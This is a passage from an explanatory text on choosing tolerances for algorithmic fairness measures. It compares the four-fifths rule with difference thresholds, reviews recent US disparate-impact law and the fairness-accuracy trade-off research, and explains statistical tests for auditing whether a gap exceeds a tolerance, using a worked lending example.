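The four-fifths rule has the opposite weakness. At the limit, group B's rate is 0.8 times group A's, so A's rate is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times B's. The largest permitted gap is therefore a quarter of B's rate:

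largest gap = 1.25 × selection rate of B − selection rate of B = 0.25 × selection rate of B

If the bank accepts 4% of group B, it can accept at most 5% of group A, a gap of 1 point. If it accepts 80% of group B, it can accept everyone in group A, a gap of 20 points. If it accepts more than 80% of group B, no gap in A's favour can break the rule.

For any other ratio r, (1 ÷ r − 1) replaces 0.25. Conversely, a tolerance of d for the difference allows a ratio as low as B's rate ÷ (B's rate + d). The table compares the two common tolerances.

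| Selection rate of B | Largest gap under the four-fifths rule (points) | Lowest ratio under a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4% | 1 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.80 |
| 31% | 7.75 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.94 |

The two tolerances set the same limit only when the bank accepts 25% of group A and 20% of group B. The four-fifths rule is stricter at lower acceptance rates, and the tolerance of 0.05 is stricter at higher ones. An employer that hires one applicant in a hundred could satisfy a tolerance of 0.05 with almost any pattern of hiring, and a school that admits nearly everyone could satisfy the four-fifths rule just as easily.

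Feldman and colleagues' main theorem follows from the same quarter. Suppose someone tries to guess applicants' groups from the bank's decisions alone, guessing A for everyone accepted and B for everyone refused. The guess is wrong for the 55% of group A whom the bank refuses and the 31% of group B whom it accepts, so the balanced error rate is 43%. In general:

balanced error rate = (1 − prediction gap) ÷ 2

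At the limit of the four-fifths rule, the gap is β/4, where β is group B's selection rate. Substituting this gives:

ε = (1 − β/4) ÷ 2 = 1/2 − β/8

For the bank, β is 0.31 and ε is about 46.1%. The actual error rate of 43% is lower, so the decisions reveal more about applicants' groups than the rule allows. The theorem extends this to datasets by showing that some classifier that selects a share β of the minority can break the rule exactly when someone can predict people's group from their other attributes with a balanced error rate of ε or less.

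When β is 80%, ε is 40%. When β is 4%, ε is 49.5%, which is very hard to distinguish from a coin toss. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a company could make discrimination harder to detect by interviewing many minority applicants it doesn't intend to hire, which would lower β. This might defeat their test, but it would lower the company's ratio under the four-fifths rule. If a company hires 20 of 100 minority applicants and 25% of everyone else, its ratio is 0.8. If it interviews another 100 minority applicants and hires none, the ratio falls to 0.4.

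### The bank under several tolerances

Applying both common tolerances to the bank's rates gives different verdicts for different measures.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Difference (A − B) | Within 0.05? | Ratio (B ÷ A) | Within 0.8 to 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% | 0.14 | No | 0.69 | No |
| Refusal rate | 55% | 69% | −0.14 | No | 1.255 | No |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 0 | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
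| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0 | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 77% | 0.115 | No | 0.87 | Yes |
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% | −0.02 | Yes | 1.02 | Yes |

The choice of measure matters more here than the choice of tolerance. The bank's true and false positive rates are equal across groups, so they pass under any tolerance, while its selection rates fail under both the ratio and the difference tolerance. The result depends on the tolerance only for positive predictive value, which passes as a ratio and fails as a difference.

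The tolerance determines how much the bank would have to change. If the bank left group A's loans alone, it would need to make 16 more loans in group B to bring the prediction gap down to 0.10, 20 more to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and 36 more to reach 0.05. So a tolerance of 0.10 is a little more lenient than the four-fifths rule at this bank, but it would be far stricter than the rule at a bank that accepted 80% of group B.

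Changing the threshold can also change whether a classifier passes a test. In the earlier example of one ranking with several thresholds, the strict bank accepts 10% of group A and 5.8% of group B. Its gap of 4.2 points is within a tolerance of 0.05 (5 points), but its ratio of 0.58 fails the four-fifths rule. The lenient bank accepts 90% of group A and 83.2% of group B. Its gap of 6.8 points exceeds the tolerance, but its ratio of 0.92 passes the four-fifths rule.

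### The same limit for other measures

The agencies wrote the four-fifths rule for selection rates, but some tools apply it to error rates and accuracy too. Aequitas, one of the tools Watkins and colleagues examined, gave a "pass" to any measure, including the false positive rate, if the ratio between groups was between 0.8 and 1.25. *fairmodels* applies the same range to selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates, positive predictive values and accuracy.

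The limit is lenient for rates close to 100% and strict for rates close to zero. Suppose a model is right about 96% of group A and 80% of group B. The ratio is 0.83, which passes, although the error rate is five times as high for group B. The same model would fail if its developer reported error rates instead of accuracy. If the false positive rates are 1% and 1.5%, the ratio of 1.5 fails, although the difference is only half a percentage point.

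In Wiśniewski and Biecek's example with the German credit records, a logistic regression passed on four of the five measures. It failed on the false positive rate because women with bad recorded credit were less likely than men with bad recorded credit to be predicted as good risks. A random forest passed on all five, though the test was easy because they evaluated the models on the data used to train them. The package prints the number of measures passed as a summary of the model, but this count gives equal weight to measures that can conflict and that suit different purposes.

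They call the four-fifths rule "a good guideline to adhere to", though they let users change the value and advise them to consider whether a case needs different criteria. That advice is reasonable, but a user who doesn't know where 0.8 came from has little basis for choosing another value.

### Is a fixed value worth having?

The best argument for a fixed tolerance is that everyone knows it in advance. An employer can check its own hiring before an agency does, using only the number of applicants and hires in each group. The agencies in 1978 had just spent years with two sets of guidelines and wanted employers to face one standard. An agency with few investigators also needs a way to choose which employers to investigate.

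A fixed tolerance is also harder to bargain over. If the bank calculates its gap before discussing what is tolerable, it will be tempted to settle on 15 points. The bank already has plenty of leeway to argue its gap down through its choice of explanatory variables, and a negotiable tolerance would give it more.

These are good reasons to choose the tolerance before seeing the results, but they don't favour 0.8 over 0.7 or require the same value for every bank and measure. A rule that adjusts the tolerance to the data would be just as predictable if the bank committed to the rule beforehand.

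The strongest objection to using 0.8 in a tool that prints "pass" is that the result is usually treated as final. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a low ratio started an inquiry, in which the employer could defend its procedure and the agencies could take account of small numbers or unusual recruiting. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculated how often such a rule would find adverse impact where none existed, and how often it would miss real cases. Both kinds of mistake are tolerable if someone investigates further, but after a tool prints "pass", usually no one does, so missed cases go uncorrected.

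A sharp limit also lets a very small difference decide whether the bank passes. If the bank gave loans to 143 people in group B, its ratio would be 0.794 and it would fail, but with 144 it would pass. One loan makes almost no difference to group B, so nobody should treat the two results as different findings about the bank.

Watkins and colleagues add that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a US court to find disparate impact, although Žliobaitė describes the rule as a benchmark in US courts. Courts give more weight to significance tests. The plaintiff has to choose an appropriate population for comparison and show what caused the disparity, and the employer can then argue that its practice is necessary for the business. Watkins and colleagues want computer scientists to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact", because users may think that a passing score protects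 them legally.

That seems right as a point about law. It is less persuasive against a bank that knows 0.8 is arbitrary and uses it internally to decide when to investigate, which is close to what the agencies had in mind.

### The law in late 2026

The four-fifths rule has outlasted the federal government's support for it. In May 2023 the EEOC was still extending the framework with *Title VII and AI* (2023), which explained how employers could assess adverse impact in selection tools that use AI. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 rejected disparate-impact liability. That December the Justice Department removed it from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal funds. The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Kalpana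 Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools with inherent biases.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues mainly that employers who face liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it, and that the government may not pressure them to do what it could not do itself. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had discriminated by throwing out the results of a fire department promotion exam. White firefighters had done better than others on the exam, and the city feared being sued.

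The opinion would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A challenger would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less. A ratio below 0.8 would then have little effect, because the employer would no longer have to produce a study showing that its test predicts performance. The Justice Department said in its announcement that businesses could use aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores without breaking the law merely because groups' results differ.

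CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* points out that the opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. Workers can therefore still bring disparate impact claims themselves, though employers will probably cite the opinion in their defence. The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts that statistics can be part of the evidence for intentional discrimination.

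The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared, and a week later the eCFR, the online federal code, still included the Labor Department's copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. The EEOC plans to rescind its version. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued one. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

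The retreat extends beyond employment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its lending rules in April 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission cut back its own approach to disparate impact in August (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*).

States and cities can keep their own rules. Some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent audit of automated tools for employment decisions. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios, the quantities used in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no ratio that a tool has to reach, although *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* refers to employers that receive "a failing audit". An employer can publish a ratio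 of 0.6 and comply with the audit requirement, but the figure might help someone sue under another law.

EU law sets no number either. The racial equality directive doesn't define how large a disadvantage must be to count as indirect discrimination. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight, but it sets no maximum gap or minimum ratio.

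The Uniform Guidelines apply only to employment, so they don't cover the bank's loans. If the bank adopts 0.8 or 0.05, it can't defend the figure by saying the law required it.

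## Should the tolerance depend on the dataset?

What a tolerance of 0.05 would cost the bank depends on its data gap. A perfect predictor reproduces the data gap, so every decision that the bank changes to narrow the gap becomes a mistake. One extra loan in group B raises B's selection rate by 1/400, while one extra refusal in group A lowers A's rate by only 1/600, so it is cheapest to change decisions in the smaller group. Žliobaitė, building on earlier work by Kamiran and colleagues, gives the least accuracy that a perfect predictor can lose:

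accuracy lost = min(α, 1 − α) × (d0 − d)

Here α is group A's share of the applicants, d0 is the data gap and d is the gap that remains. At the bank α is 0.6, so the multiplier is 0.4. To cut the gap from 20 points to 5, the bank must make 0.15 × 400 = 60 loans to people in group B who are not creditworthy, which lowers accuracy by 6 points. With the same group sizes, the same tolerance doesn't lower accuracy at all if the data gap is 5 points, but lowers it by 14 points if the data gap is 40. If the bank can afford only 420 loans, it must also refuse a creditworthy applicant in group A for each extra loan in group B. It then needs 36 such swaps, and the loss of accuracy rises from 6 points to 7.2.

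Real classifiers can often narrow a gap with less loss of accuracy, because many of their predictions are uncertain. Suppose the bank cuts its actual gap from 14 points to 5 by lending to 36 more people in group B, each with a 45% chance of being creditworthy. Each loan changes a decision that had a 55% chance of being right to one that has a 45% chance, so the bank expects to make 3.6 fewer correct decisions, which lowers its accuracy by about a third of a point.

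### Judging a model by what its dataset allows

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, argue that using the same tolerance for every dataset is impractical if models must also be accurate. They imagine one community where crime rates are the same for all racial groups and another where historical factors have left one group with a higher rate. Keeping the gap below 10 points would reduce a crime-prediction model's accuracy more in the second community.

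They propose estimating a trade-off curve for each dataset, which gives the smallest gap that models of a given type can achieve at each level of accuracy:

smallest gap at accuracy ψ = minimum gap among models with accuracy of at least ψ

If perfect prediction were possible at the bank, the curve would be a straight line, with a gap of 20 points at 100% accuracy, 5 points at 94%, and zero at 92%. With real data nobody knows the curve, so Taufiq and colleagues estimate it in two steps.

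They start by training a neural network to minimise its prediction error plus λ times a penalty for the gap. A larger λ produces a smaller gap and usually lower accuracy, so each value of λ gives one point on the curve. Training a separate network for each value is slow, so they adapt a method called You Only Train Once (YOTO), which trains a single network on many values of λ, supplied as an extra input. Training it took about 105 minutes, while most of the other methods they tested needed 40 models at about 100 minutes each.

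They then put a confidence interval around the curve, using data kept out of training. The upper limit is straightforward. If, after allowing for sampling error, the network is at least 85% accurate and has a gap of at most 8 points, the smallest achievable gap at 85% accuracy can't be more than 8 points. The lower limit is harder to set, because a better model might exist that nobody has trained. They estimate the network's shortfall by training two more models separately and measuring how much these outperform it.

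The experiments used the Adult census data, COMPAS records of reoffending, photographs of smiling and unsmiling celebrities, and toxic and non-toxic online comments. The curves had quite different shapes. A gap near zero was much easier to reach for the comments than for COMPAS. The difference in selection rates grew gradually with accuracy on the Adult and COMPAS data, but for the photographs it rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%.

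Taufiq and colleagues also used the intervals to find models with needlessly large gaps. Of the models produced by adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to detect people's group from the predictions, 45% lay above the interval. That figure fell to 20% after they allowed for sampling error in those models' results. The lower limits are less secure. Hardly any models fell below them overall, but 80% of one set of separately trained models reportedly did for equalized odds on COMPAS. The 80% figure may be a misprint, because it conflicts with the paper's statement that YOTO did better than those models.

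*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the curve using only each person's group and probability of having the favourable label. This curve is a limit for every possible classifier, not just one type of network. Reaching it requires a different threshold for each group, and the threshold for the smaller group moves further. A lender that may not use race or sex in its decisions can't set separate thresholds for those groups. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) calculates separate limits depending on whether the classifier may use the protected attribute and whether its other inputs may correlate with it. It would be fairer to judge the bank against the limit for the rules it has to follow.

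A developer who relies on a curve estimated from limited data can also be wrong about who benefits. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study a single model that serves two groups, and measure fairness by the difference in the groups' prediction errors. They show that estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the overall loss is small. They advise a lender with no other information about its applicants to collect repayment data on similar numbers of people from each group if the characteristics that predict default differ a lot between the groups.

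Even with an exact curve, the bank would still have to choose a point on it. Taufiq and colleagues call the gaps inside their interval "permissible", but somebody first has to decide how accurate the model must be, and that decision needs as much justification as a tolerance of 0.05.

### A laxer standard for a worse record

Suppose a regulator requires 94% accuracy and accepts the smallest prediction gap achievable at that level. If the labels could be predicted perfectly and the groups were the same sizes as the bank's, that gap would be 5 points for a lender with a data gap of 20 points, and 25 points for a lender with a data gap of 40. If the second lender's data gap is larger because its loan officers wrongly marked down people in group B, then the regulator allows it a gap five times as large because of past discrimination. The same problem arises in the example of the two communities,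 where a higher recorded crime rate may partly reflect heavier policing.

How serious this is depends on why the groups differ. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) contrasts the view that differences between groups are legitimate results of effort, talent or choice with the view that they result from systemic inequity and call for intervention. The estimated curve is the same under both views, but a tolerance that grows with the data gap is easy to defend under the first and very hard under the second.

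The objection is much weaker if the curve is used only to reject models that have a larger gap than another model with the same accuracy. The bank can't defend the larger gap on grounds of accuracy, whatever caused the gap in its data.

### Is the accuracy cost real?

Some researchers argue that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is partly an artefact of measuring accuracy against tainted labels. In the earlier version of the loan example, the records wrongly list 80 creditworthy people in group B as not creditworthy. A classifier that reproduces those records perfectly is right about only 92% of applicants. If the bank makes 60 more loans in group B to cut the gap to 5 points, accuracy measured against the records falls from 100% to 94%, no matter which applicants in group B get the loans.

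The bank's true accuracy depends on who gets the 60 loans. If they all go to mislabelled people, true accuracy rises from 92% to 98%. If the bank picks 60 people at random from the 280 it would have refused, only about 17 of them will be creditworthy, and true accuracy falls to about 89%. Tainted labels therefore make the measured loss of accuracy unreliable, but a smaller gap doesn't automatically make decisions more accurate.

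The simulations by Wick and colleagues support the argument when the groups are truly equal. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) summarises their conclusion as saying that the trade-off is a "false notion" if the test labels are as biased as the training labels. That is too sweeping, because parity reduced accuracy in their COMPAS simulation when the groups differed and label bias was small. The 2025 paper also cites Menon and Williamson's result that maximum accuracy and fairness are compatible only if the label is independent of the protected attribute.

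Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, also conclude that the trade-off disappears on ideal data, but for a different reason. They prove that for any classifier that satisfies equal opportunity but is less accurate than it could be on the given data, there is an ideal population for which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. The proof doesn't show that this population resembles the bank's applicants. Their model also takes the labels as correct and attributes the bias to the inputs, which separate creditworthy people from others less well in the disadvantaged group. With those inputs, satisfying equal opportunity does lower accuracy. The remedy they analyse is to collect further inputs that better separate creditworthy people from others in that group.

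Cofone (2025) makes a legal version of the argument in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a draft paper. An employer that wants good employees might train a model to find candidates who resemble its current ones. High accuracy at finding such candidates is not necessarily worth protecting. Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. That seems right, but a particular lender with sound repayment records might still face one. Cofone also argues that measures such as equalized odds can't conflict with accuracy because they include it. That doesn't follow, because equalized odds requires error rates to be equal across groups rather than low, so a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies it.

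The largest body of evidence against a universal trade-off between accuracy and fairness comes from property tax. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26 million house sales in the US, where owners of cheaper houses tend to pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. When the researchers added information about properties to simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. But fairness here means tax in proportion to value, which a perfectly accurate assessment guarantees. In lending, better information can widen the gap between selection rates. Still, the tax study shows that a poor model may have room to improve in both accuracy and fairness.

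The choice of measure matters within lending too. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes that enforcing statistical parity tends to reduce accuracy, while enforcing measures based on error rates often reduces it little or not at all. A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity with no loss of accuracy, because it already approves everyone who is creditworthy. Dutta and colleagues' analysis suggests that enforcing equal opportunity can reduce accuracy substantially when the inputs are much less informative about one group.

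If the labels are accurate and base rates differ, simple arithmetic gives the accuracy a perfect predictor would lose under parity. If the labels are biased, the bank doesn't know how much accuracy it would lose, or whether it would lose any. A lender that cites the trade-off to justify a large gap should first show that its labels are reliable.

### Other ways to adapt the tolerance

The bank could forbid only amplification, meaning a prediction gap larger than the data gap. It could limit the normalised difference, which is the gap as a share of the largest possible gap. Or it could set a maximum loss of accuracy and choose the least unequal model within that limit. The table applies these rules to perfect predictors with the bank's group sizes. Group A's base rate is 50% and group B's is 30% or 10%.

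| Rule | Largest gap allowed, data gap of 20 points | Largest gap allowed, data gap of 40 points | Accuracy lost, data gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance of 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| No amplification | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Normalised difference of at most 0.10, same number of loans | 7 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Accuracy budget of 2 points | 15 | 35 | 2 |

If the recorded difference in creditworthiness is real, the last column shows the correct decisions lost under each rule. If the difference comes entirely from wrong labels, the groups are equally creditworthy, and any gap a rule allows is discrimination.

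**No amplification.** This rule never forces the bank to make a decision it knows to be wrong when the data gap is legitimate, but it lets the bank reproduce all of a gap that comes from discrimination. The rule can be too lenient even when the labels are right. The bank's actual classifier has equal error rates and a gap of 14 points, 6 below the limit. The bank could refuse another 24 creditworthy people in group B, which would cut the approval rate for creditworthy people in that group from 80% to 60%, and still pass. Yeom and Tschantz's test, which multiplies the data gap by the share of it that is real, would tighten the limit, but only for a bank that can estimate that share.

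**A limit on the normalised difference** adapts the tolerance to the overall selection rate. With a limit of 0.10, the bank's actual classifier, which accepts 39.4% of applicants, could have a gap of 6.6 percentage points, while a lender that accepts 5% could have a gap of only 0.8 points. The tolerance doesn't loosen when the gap in the data is larger, which answers the objection about biased records. It therefore also makes no allowance for real differences, so it hurts an accurate lender about as much as a fixed tolerance of 0.05 does.

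*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies sets of models with nearly the same accuracy. Such sets have a use in US disparate impact law, where a challenger can defeat a company's defence by finding a less discriminatory alternative that serves the business equally well.

The researchers first estimate each person's probability of having the favourable label, and start from the decisions that are most likely to be right. Reversing a decision lowers expected accuracy a little if the probability is close to 50% and a lot if it is close to 0% or 100%. To narrow the gap in selection rates, they accept more people from the group with the lower rate and refuse more from the other, starting in each group with the reversals that lower accuracy least. They stop when the gap is gone or they have used up the allowed loss of accuracy.

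On the German credit data and a set of health records, this removed the whole gap in selection rates and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On the Adult data, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than 2 points. Models picked at random from the same sets had much larger gaps than the best ones, so a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find a model with a small gap. Repeated attempts helped on the German data, where the best of about 40 random models could be expected to cut the gap by 46% if accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 2 points.

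These losses in accuracy are close to the smallest possible, because Dai and colleagues consider every assignment of decisions, including many that no ordinary training method would produce, and use the protected attribute to choose which decisions to reverse. With trained models, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports a loss of about 2% in accuracy for halving the gap on either the German or the Adult data. A lender's estimate of how much accuracy it would lose by reducing the gap on its own dataset therefore depends on how thoroughly it searches for alternatives, and a lender that wants to keep a large gap has a reason to search less thoroughly.

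Narrowing the gap also changes who gets a loan. When the method removed the gap on the German data, it reversed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Dai and colleagues worry that this exposes women to more arbitrary decisions. But the method reverses decisions only in the direction that narrows the gap, so every reversal in the group with the lower selection rate turns a refusal into an acceptance.

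How far the budget can reduce the gap depends on the inputs as well as the gap in the data. If the bank could predict perfectly, a budget of 2 points would allow 20 more loans in group B and leave a gap of 15 points. If many applicants were close to the threshold, as in the German data, the same budget might remove the gap. The rule limits what the bank sacrifices when the groups really differ in creditworthiness, but it can leave most of the discrimination in place when the labels are wrong. Even then, unlike a ban on amplification, it makes the bank look for a less unequal model.

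Dai and colleagues advise companies to set the largest budget that their business can accept, because the number of models to choose from grows very quickly with it. The bank would do better to set that budget in money. A bad loan and a missed good one lower accuracy equally, but if a default costs three times what a good loan earns, 20 bad loans lose as much as 60 good ones earn.

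## How sure can an auditor be that a gap exceeds the tolerance?

The bank measured its 14-point gap on 1,000 applicants. That figure is exact for those applicants, but the same classifier would have given a somewhat different gap on a different 1,000. This uncertainty matters if the bank wants to know whether the classifier's gap exceeds the tolerance across the wider pool of people who might apply.

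The standard error measures how much a gap typically varies by chance from one sample to the next. If q is a group's selection rate and n its number of applicants:

standard error = √[q(A) × (1 − q(A)) ÷ n(A) + q(B) × (1 − q(B)) ÷ n(B)]

The standard error of the bank's gap is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 600 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 400), or about 0.031. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, so it runs from 0.08 to 0.20. The whole interval is above a tolerance of 0.05, so the bank's gap almost certainly exceeds that tolerance. A tolerance of 0.10 falls inside the interval, so an auditor can't tell from these applicants whether the gap exceeds it.

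If the same rates came from a tenth as many people, the standard error would be √10 times as large and the interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.33. That range includes zero as well as gaps more than twice the measured one.

Measures that need labels use fewer people. Equal opportunity compares only the 300 creditworthy applicants in group A with the 120 in group B. Both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, but the interval for the difference is ±0.085. If only 10% of group B were creditworthy, the comparison would use only 40 people from that group, and the interval would widen to ±0.13.

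### Different from zero, above the tolerance, or below it

A conventional significance test calculates how often a gap this large would arise by chance if the true gap were zero. For the bank, that is less than once in 100,000 samples. But the test does not show whether the gap is large. With 1,000 times as many applicants and selection rates of 45% and 44%, the one-point gap would be about ten standard errors from zero but still within every tolerance considered so far.

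The opposite mistake, treating a non-significant gap as evidence of fairness, is more dangerous. With only 100 applicants, a gap of 14 points is not statistically significant, and a bank might report that the audit "found no discrimination". But if the true gap is 14 points, a test on a sample that small will miss it about 70% of the time. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that significance testing cannot provide positive evidence of fairness. Relying on it also gives a company that wants to pass the audit a reason to supply as little data as possible.

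They recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators adopted to establish that two medicines work alike, rather than that nobody had detected a difference. The auditor starts by assuming that the gap is at or beyond the tolerance, and the company has to show otherwise. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the usual 5% level, the company passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance. Huang and Hooker's audit has three possible outcomes: pass, fail and insufficient information. Under a similar rule in the table, the bank fails only if the whole interval is beyond the tolerance.

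| Measure | Measured gap | 90% interval | Tolerance of 0.05 | Tolerance of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.19 | Fail | Insufficient |
| Selection rate, 100 applicants | 0.14 | −0.02 to 0.30 | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| True positive rate | 0 | −0.07 to 0.07 | Insufficient | Pass |
| False positive rate | 0 | −0.04 to 0.04 | Pass | Pass |
| Positive predictive value | 0.115 | 0.045 to 0.18 | Insufficient | Insufficient |

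The bank's sample is too small to show that the real difference in true positive rates is below 5 points, even though the measured rates are equal and so appeared to pass at any tolerance. To show this, the bank would need slightly more than 2,000 applicants, and the measured difference would have to stay at zero.

An auditor's certainty depends on getting the standard error right. Huang and Hooker examined premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois and tested whether other rating factors were acting as stand-ins for race. The test measures how far a coefficient shifts between a regression that includes race and one that doesn't. The standard formula overstates the uncertainty in that shift because it treats the regressions as independent, although both describe the same prices. With this formula, the test flagged none of the insurers. With the corrected formula, all 34 shifts were statistically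 significant, but only 16 also exceeded the threshold. Because the data described ZIP codes rather than customers, Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration, not a judgment of any insurer.

### Certifying a violation and screening for one

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, a paper from October, build the tolerance into the hypotheses:

acceptable: 0 ≤ gap ≤ ε₀

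violation: gap > ε₀

The auditor decides in advance which group might be worse off. (For auditors who can't, *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has a two-sided version that accepts any gap within an interval such as −ε to ε.)

An acceptable gap is most likely to be mistaken for a violation when it exactly equals the tolerance. Tang and colleagues therefore set the test to wrongly report a violation 5% of the time when the true gap equals the tolerance, which guarantees a lower rate when the gap is smaller. Suppose the bank's tolerance is 0.10. With a standard error of 0.031, the auditor would certify a violation only if the measured gap exceeded about 0.15, so the bank's measured gap of 0.14 would be just too small. A true gap of 0.10 would produce a measured gap above that threshold one time in 20, and a true gap of 0.05 would do so about one time in 2,000.

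The same test gives a lower bound on the true gap. For the bank, this bound is 0.089, so an auditor could certify a violation of any tolerance below that. A bound between zero and the tolerance means the gap is real but may be acceptable. A bound of zero means the auditor has not established a gap in that direction.

Tang and colleagues use empirical likelihood instead of the standard error formula. Empirical likelihood gives each person in the data a weight, chosen so that the weighted gap equals a candidate value. The more unequal the weights have to be, the less plausible the candidate value is. This method doesn't assume a bell curve, which helps in small or skewed samples.

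A test that rarely gives false alarms will miss many real violations. If the bank's true gap is 14 points and the tolerance is 10, an auditor with 1,000 applicants would fail to certify the violation almost two times in three. Such a strict test may be right for deciding whether to impose a fine, but not when a developer is looking for early signs of trouble. Tang and colleagues therefore propose screening tests that accept more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance. They compared the two kinds of test in simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people each, where the outcome was a score with a standard deviation of 1 and the tolerance was 0.25.

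| Simulated audit | Certifying test | Most sensitive screening test |
|---|---|---|
| All gaps zero: audits with a false flag | 0% | 30% |
| All gaps exactly at the tolerance: audits with a false flag | 5% | 90% |
| Half the groups 0.25 over the tolerance: violations found | 19% | 58% |
| Same audits: average share of flags that were false | 4% | 16% |

The screening test finds three times as many violations as the certifying test, but part of it compares two random halves of the same group. The expected difference between the halves is zero whatever the group's gap, so this part adds false alarms unrelated to the gap. An auditor who wants more sensitivity could instead run the certifying test with a higher error rate. By the paper's large-sample formulas, the screening test raises a false alarm 12.6% of the time when the gap equals the tolerance. If a violation is large enough for the screening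 test to catch it about 52% of the time, the certifying test with the same 12.6% rate would catch it 60% of the time. It would also raise fewer false alarms when the gap is within the tolerance.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a high-risk rating from COMPAS was right more often for black defendants than for white ones. Their certifying test gave a lower bound of 2.5 percentage points for the gap at 90% confidence. At both 90% and 95% confidence, the test certified that the gap exceeded a tolerance of 1 point, but not that it exceeded a tolerance of 3 points.

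The bound is probably too high, because the calculation treats the rate for white defendants as if it were known exactly. In ProPublica's published counts, 1,369 of 2,174 black defendants with such a rating reoffended, as did 505 of 854 white defendants, so the rates differ by 3.8 percentage points. Treating the rate for white defendants as exact reproduces the bound of 2.5 points. Allowing for error in both rates lowers it to 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 points at 95%, so an auditor could certify a violation of the 1-point tolerance at 90% confidence but not at 95%.

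### What a small group can reveal

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, adapt the test to the size of the group. They count the people accepted and refused, inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use an interval like the bank's. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by assuming that every combination of the four shares is equally plausible and updates that assumption with the counts. They draw many possible sets of shares from the result, calculate the gap for each, and report the range of the middle 95% of gaps. The ethnic group B2 from the earlier example would need this method, since the bank accepted only 16 of its 100 members.

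An auditor can learn little from a very small group, whatever the method. If a classifier refuses 30% of applicants overall, it must refuse at least six members of a group of ten before the test detects a disadvantage. If it refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse nine. If it refuses 90%, a group of fewer than 35 can never show a significant disadvantage, even if every member is refused, because 35 refusals out of 35 would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 35). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls this region a "no-power zone".

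Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed tolerance of 0.1 on the Adult and COMPAS data, using 20 different training and test splits of each dataset. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded 0.1 in about half of the splits, but their test never reported a violation. For a large group in Adult, their test reported a violation even though the gap stayed below 0.1.

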